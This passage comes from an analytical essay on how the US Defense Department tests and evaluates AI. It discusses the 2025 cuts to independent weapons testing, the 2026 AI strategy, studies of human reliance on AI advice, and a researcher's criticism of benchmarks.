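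In March 2025 the think tank CNAS (2025) published Josh Wallin's *Safe and Effective*, which calls for "rigorous, testable metrics" for compliance with the Responsible AI principles. If these metrics support individual sub-claims, they are compatible with CDAO's earlier rejection of a single number. For example, a team can measure how long an operator takes to disengage a system without treating the result as enough to decide whether the system is responsible.

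Wallin also recommends contract terms that make companies share more about how they design their systems. In a response to GAO's 2025 survey, the Air Force complained that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a small news site's account of the GAO report. Without that information, a program would struggle to support the third row of the drone program's case.

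### The 2025 cuts to independent testing

Two months after Wallin's report, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced the office best placed to provide independent review. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memorandum of 27 May, he ordered DOT&E to end any functions the law did not require and to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. He also ended its contractor support within a week, though the office could ask for some of it back. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

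DOT&E had 89 authorised civilian posts that May and 30 in June, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number had risen to 45 by January 2026, about half the May number. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, although GAO says several factors contributed to the drop.

Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to oversee, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that units would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Halting one support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. These accounts come from people who had lost most of their colleagues, but GAO itself concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight.

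In War on the Rocks, the last two directors before the cuts urged the department to reinvest in testing that combines new tools with experienced people. Outsiders may also find it harder to judge the results. Terrill reports that the department has decided to end its public reports on weapons testing (*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026).

### The 2026 strategy and the Responsible AI division

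Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 changed how the department weighs delay against error. In it, the Department of War (2026) states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements to remove "blockers", including testing.

The board cannot waive DOT&E's legal duties, but the law does not protect CDAO's frameworks or its advice on assurance cases in the same way. A programme that finds them slow could presumably ask the board to let it skip them. The strategy does not mention assurance cases, and the board's existence does not show that it has waived any particular test.

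The strategy also changes the emphasis of "Responsible AI." Under that heading, Hegseth rejects models with ideological "tuning" and those whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. He orders CDAO to create benchmarks for a model's "objectivity" within 90 days and to align its existing AI guidance with the memorandum. Objectivity benchmarks would do little to show whether the drone program works in haze. Hegseth does not repeal the five ethical principles, and in October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as how the department implements them.

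Staheli's old division, Responsible AI, had already moved away from the testers. Both belonged to AI Assurance in 2022, but a February 2025 organisation chart (CDAO, 2025) appears to place Responsible AI under the deputy for policy, and assurance under the deputy for acquisition. In August 2025 the department moved all of CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. CDAO now sits beside the developmental test office, which could help the two work together. The same under secretary also runs the Barrier Removal Board.

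The division still existed but was short of staff when GAO reported in October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that a coordinating council on Responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during that period. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. However, CDAO's *Organization*, a 2026 account of the office's structure and mission, does not mention the division, and it is unclear whether the division has a place in the renamed Super Intelligence Office.

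## Measuring reliability and trust when people are part of the system

Two of the four sub-claims in the drone program's assurance case are that the analysts can keep up with the false alarms and that they stop using the detector when haze builds up. The detector's score on labelled images supports neither claim. In 2014, Staheli was already working on how to collect evidence about the people using a system, in a field where many researchers collected none.

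### The 2014 survey

Cyber-security analysts often monitor their networks with visualisations, such as a map of connections that highlights unusual traffic. *Visualization Evaluation for Cyber Security*, a 2014 survey by Staheli, Yu and colleagues, examined how researchers had judged whether such tools worked. The Defense Department sponsored the survey, but it is not about military AI. Staheli was the first of eight authors, six of them from Lincoln Laboratory.

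The group reviewed 130 papers from ten years of VizSec, the research community for cybersecurity visualization, and found some form of evaluation in 49. They sorted the evaluations by what the researchers measured, which part of the system they examined and which technique they used. They also noted whether users took part and whether those users were experts. Many papers were hard to sort because they gave so little detail, and the survey does not report how often two coders agreed.

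According to the survey's text, 46% of the evaluations involved no users, 32% involved experts and 10% involved non-experts, with the rest unspecified. The counts in its table instead give 49% with no users and 23% with experts, so the share with no users is best described as nearly half. These percentages are shares of evaluations, and 81 of the 130 papers had no evaluation, so well over half of the papers reported no test with users.

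Staheli and colleagues defined a visualisation system to include the machine, the person using it and the setting, so the person's goals, habits of thought and workplace all count. On this definition, the drone program includes the detector, the screen, the analyst, the order she is working under and the nine hours she has already worked that shift. The survey lists ten dimensions that an evaluation might cover, and the questions in the last column apply them to the drone program.

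| Dimension | Papers | A question for the drone program |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of features | 27 | Do analysts use the zoom and the alerts? |
| Usability and ease of learning | 16 | How long does a new analyst need? |
| Insight | 15 | Do analysts notice patterns they would have missed? |
| Task performance | 14 | Do they find the vehicles in time? |
| User experience and preference | 11 | Do they like working with it? |
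| Efficiency of the algorithm | 8 | Does the detector keep up with the video? |
| Fit between components | 6 | Does it work with the mapping software? |
| Mental workload | 3 | How hard must they concentrate? |
| Effect on collaboration | 2 | Can two analysts share a search? |
| Physical demand | 1 | Does it strain their eyes? |

The rarely measured dimensions can matter a great deal in an operations centre. Staheli and colleagues cite research in which brain sensors detected changes in workload while people's accuracy and preferences hardly changed. A display could therefore pass a short test that records only accuracy and still wear analysts out by the end of a shift. A longer study might catch this, but none of the surveyed papers followed users over a long period. This did not surprise the group, because security centres restrict visitors and recording, and managers are reluctant to give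 up analysts' time. Military units would probably raise the same objections.

The survey also separates formative evaluation, which improves a design, from summative evaluation, which judges the result. These correspond loosely to developmental and operational testing. The group accepted that the two overlap, since a summative evaluation of one version can guide the design of the next. When developers retrain an AI every few weeks, almost every summative evaluation will also serve this formative purpose.

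### From displays to AI

Seven years later, Kratkiewicz and colleagues applied much the same view of a system to AI in their response to NIST. They wanted to predict how human-machine teams would perform, using experiments, simulations and instruments that covered people and their surroundings as well as machines. They also wanted measures of whether an AI system improves a person's task or the mission. Staheli is the only person named on both documents, so it is plausible that she brought the idea with her, though many human-factors specialists would have said something similar.

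The group asked planners to consider both too much and too little trust, and warned that an enemy may try to make users distrust a system. An attacker could cause a system to make random errors, or tamper with the explanations it displays, until its users give up on it. For instance, an enemy might spend a week painting patterns on barn roofs that set off false alarms. If the analysts then start ignoring the detector, the enemy can move its real vehicles unnoticed, even though the detector would still score well in a test on those vehicles.

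Kratkiewicz and colleagues proposed quantifying risk by estimating the harm from false alarms and misses, in money, lives or lost opportunities, and setting acceptable levels. But they also wrote that "No single, universal metric will suffice", because goals can conflict. Making a model more robust might make it less fair or less private, so somebody has to decide which matters more.

A year later CDAO told programmes not to expect "magic" numbers for Responsible AI. As with Wallin's metrics, the two positions are compatible if the thresholds apply to separate measurements. CDAO's warning is harder to reconcile with the request for a "scoring system" by the 2021 group, which did not say whether it wanted one total or many scores. Since nobody knows whether Staheli wrote the CDAO sheet, the difference in emphasis is not evidence that she changed her mind.

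### A thousand decisions

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. An operator reviews every decision and can override it. Because there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or introduces one.

| | AI alone | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers overridden | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Right answers overridden | 0 | 20 | 90 |
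| Errors that remain | 100 | 60 | 160 |

Operator A corrects 60 of the AI's errors and introduces 20 new ones, so the team does better than the AI alone. Operator B corrects 30 and introduces 90, and the unit would be better off if he accepted every AI output. But a supervisor who only counted overrides might think B is more vigilant, because he overrides the AI 120 times and A does so 80 times.

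A questionnaire might not separate them either, since both could truthfully report that they trust the system "somewhat", which is stated trust. Calibrated trust depends on whether they accept the good outputs and reject the bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, both of which Operator B does.

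The comparison also depends on how good the AI is. Let e be the AI's error rate, h the share of its errors that the operator catches, and f the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overrides. The team's error rate is then:

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

The operator helps only if eh is greater than (1 − e)f. Operator A catches 60% of the errors and overrides about 2.2% of the correct answers, so she reduces the total number of errors when the AI is wrong 10% of the time. Suppose the developer improves the AI until it makes only 10 errors in 1,000 answers, and A's habits do not change. She catches six of the 10 errors but overrides 22 of the 990 correct answers, which leaves 26 errors, 16 more than the AI would make alone. She would probably adapt in time, but retesting only the model after an update would not show whether she had.

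Every error counts equally in these totals. If the 40 mistakes that A fails to catch are missed missile launchers, and the 20 she adds are tractors that a colleague will check again, the 40 matter far more. The 2021 group's proposal to estimate how serious each kind of mistake is would address this, at least where people can agree on the estimates.

### How people use advice in experiments

Recent experiments have found people who resemble operator B. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or assessed used cars. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with photographs, specifications and an AI's answer to help. The AI's answers matched those of a panel of three car experts 75% of the time.

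Per 1,000 decisions, the AI alone would have made 250 errors. Participants overrode 97 of its wrong answers but also 208 of its right ones, which raised the total to 361 errors.

Mishra and colleagues gave some participants separate AI verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, some a written explanation, some both, and some neither. Accuracy rose from 61.8% with neither to 66.9% with both, but mostly because people agreed with the AI more often. With the separate verdicts, they accepted 74.7% of correct advice, up from 69.8%, and overrode 35.8% of wrong advice, down from 41.9%. If the AI had been wrong half the time, the same shift would have lowered their accuracy.

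The participants took agreement between the two verdicts as a sign that the AI was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was uninformative. Agreement might well be informative in a real system, but a designer who wants to show drone analysts that two sensors both indicate a tank should test whether this helps the analysts catch mistakes or just persuades them.

People can also report less trust in an AI's wrong recommendations and still accept many of them. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 fictional cases each, with a wrong AI recommendation in 11 of them. Before learning the answers, participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than their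 trust in the correct ones, but they accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations. They rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones, including 26 cases with no recorded answer.

The clinicians accepted half of the AI's wrong advice but still improved on the AI by a wide margin. They chose correctly 66% of the time, while accepting all of its advice would have been correct only 48% of the time. The car buyers caught a somewhat smaller share of errors and did worse than the AI advising them. An acceptance rate therefore means little without the AI's error rate. The result does not show that the clinicians would have treated patients correctly, since someone can reject a wrong diagnosis without knowing the right one.

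There is less evidence about soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age, from nine countries. Each participant identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

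The two groups stated almost the same trust in AI, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from zero to one, but the cadets switched their answers at a little over half the public's rate. The paper's text and tables give different rates of switching, but this ratio holds in both. The cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for the public.

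Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets had better calibrated trust, and suggest that military education may be part of the reason. A simpler explanation for some of the gap may be that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, barely better than guessing. People who can do a task have less reason to change their answers. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI became much more familiar in between.

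The cadets' response to the testing label is more relevant to the Defense Department, because if users rely more on a system when told it has passed its tests, a careless summary of those tests can cause over-reliance. An analyst could better judge when to rely on a system from a label that read "tested in clear air, not in haze" than from one that read "extensively tested".

### Staheli's criticism of benchmarks

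Staheli's comments on benchmarks are the clearest statement about measurement that is hers alone. She made them in April 2026 at a hearing on China's data strategy, and she was discussing AI models in general, not weapons or any particular military system.

In her written testimony, Staheli calls the field "oversaturated", with many benchmarks that test similar skills. Developers tune their models to the best-known ones, so scores can rise without the models improving at other tasks. Companies choose which results to publish and use them in marketing. Small changes to the wording of a question, the model's settings or the scoring software can alter a result, and developers often leave out such details, so others cannot repeat the test. Some tests also depend on private data or software. She gives no figures for these problems.

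Suppose 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions were in a model's training data. If the model gets all of those right and 70% of the rest, it scores 76%, six points more than it would on new questions. Or suppose trivial changes in wording make its score vary in a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. A developer who tries ten wordings and publishes the best result will, on average, report a score about three points above the model's typical one. Either effect could put the weaker of two similar models ahead.

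Some of this repeats what Staheli and her co-authors wrote twelve years earlier about a much less wealthy field. In their 2014 survey, they complained that researchers described their evaluations in too little detail, and they asked the field to adopt a common framework for discussing them.

Her spoken statement was milder. In the transcript, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), she calls benchmarking "useful" before listing its faults. When a commissioner later asked whether the government should sometimes settle for models that are good enough, she replied that agencies need to match the technology to the use. She also relies on benchmarks, writing that China might close much of the practical gap with the United States while remaining "modestly behind on the largest frontier benchmarks".

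This seems a reasonable way to use benchmarks. A benchmark tests every model on the same questions, is easy to repeat once it exists, and can reveal a large difference between models or a sudden decline in one. If a retrained detector finds far fewer trucks in a fixed set of 5,000 images, the drone team will know before anyone flies. The 2021 group wanted benchmarking suites for a similar purpose, to compare systems with a baseline and with each other. But testing a detector on images doesn't measure how a tired analyst would use it. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Reality Check* that conventional evaluation concentrates on the technology and is poorly suited to studying the human and social factors that affect real use.

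### Independent evaluators and a science of measurement

Staheli proposes that impartial evaluators, which could be public bodies, consortia or accredited private organisations, run benchmarks under open, standard procedures and publish the results. She also wants investment in a "science of evaluation", including better theory, ways to detect leaked questions, and studies of whether benchmarks give similar results when repeated (reliability) and measure what their users think they measure (validity).

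A study of validity for the drone program might take six detectors with different benchmark scores and have several teams of analysts use each one in an exercise. If the teams with the higher-scoring detectors find more vehicles, the benchmark is a useful shortcut for choosing detectors. If they don't, the department should stop using it for that purpose, however reliable it is. Such studies are expensive, which may be why Staheli asks for investment as well as better habits.

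Her proposals conflict in one respect, because open procedures let others check a result but also let developers train on any questions made public. Evaluators could publish their methods and scoring rules, keep the questions secret, replace them regularly and let a second evaluator repeat the test. They would also need access to the version that users will receive, and enough money to be independent of the companies they assess. For military systems they would need typical users and mission data too, and secrecy would limit what they could publish, so outsiders would have to take more on trust.

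According to UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework*, NIST has proposed a four-stage method to help organisations design tests around their own systems' goals and risks. This is close to the application-specific testing that Staheli told the commission was missing. She has been a visiting fellow at NIST, but no NIST evaluation document is known to carry her name.

Lincoln Laboratory has an interest in this question. In the 2021 response, Kratkiewicz and colleagues recommended that government laboratories and federally funded research centres, such as their own, provide testbeds and help assess the risks of new AI. Staheli did not name the laboratory among her possible evaluators in 2026. It has relevant expertise and does not sell commercial models. But it also develops technology for the Defense Department, so someone else would have to evaluate the systems it helped to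 build.
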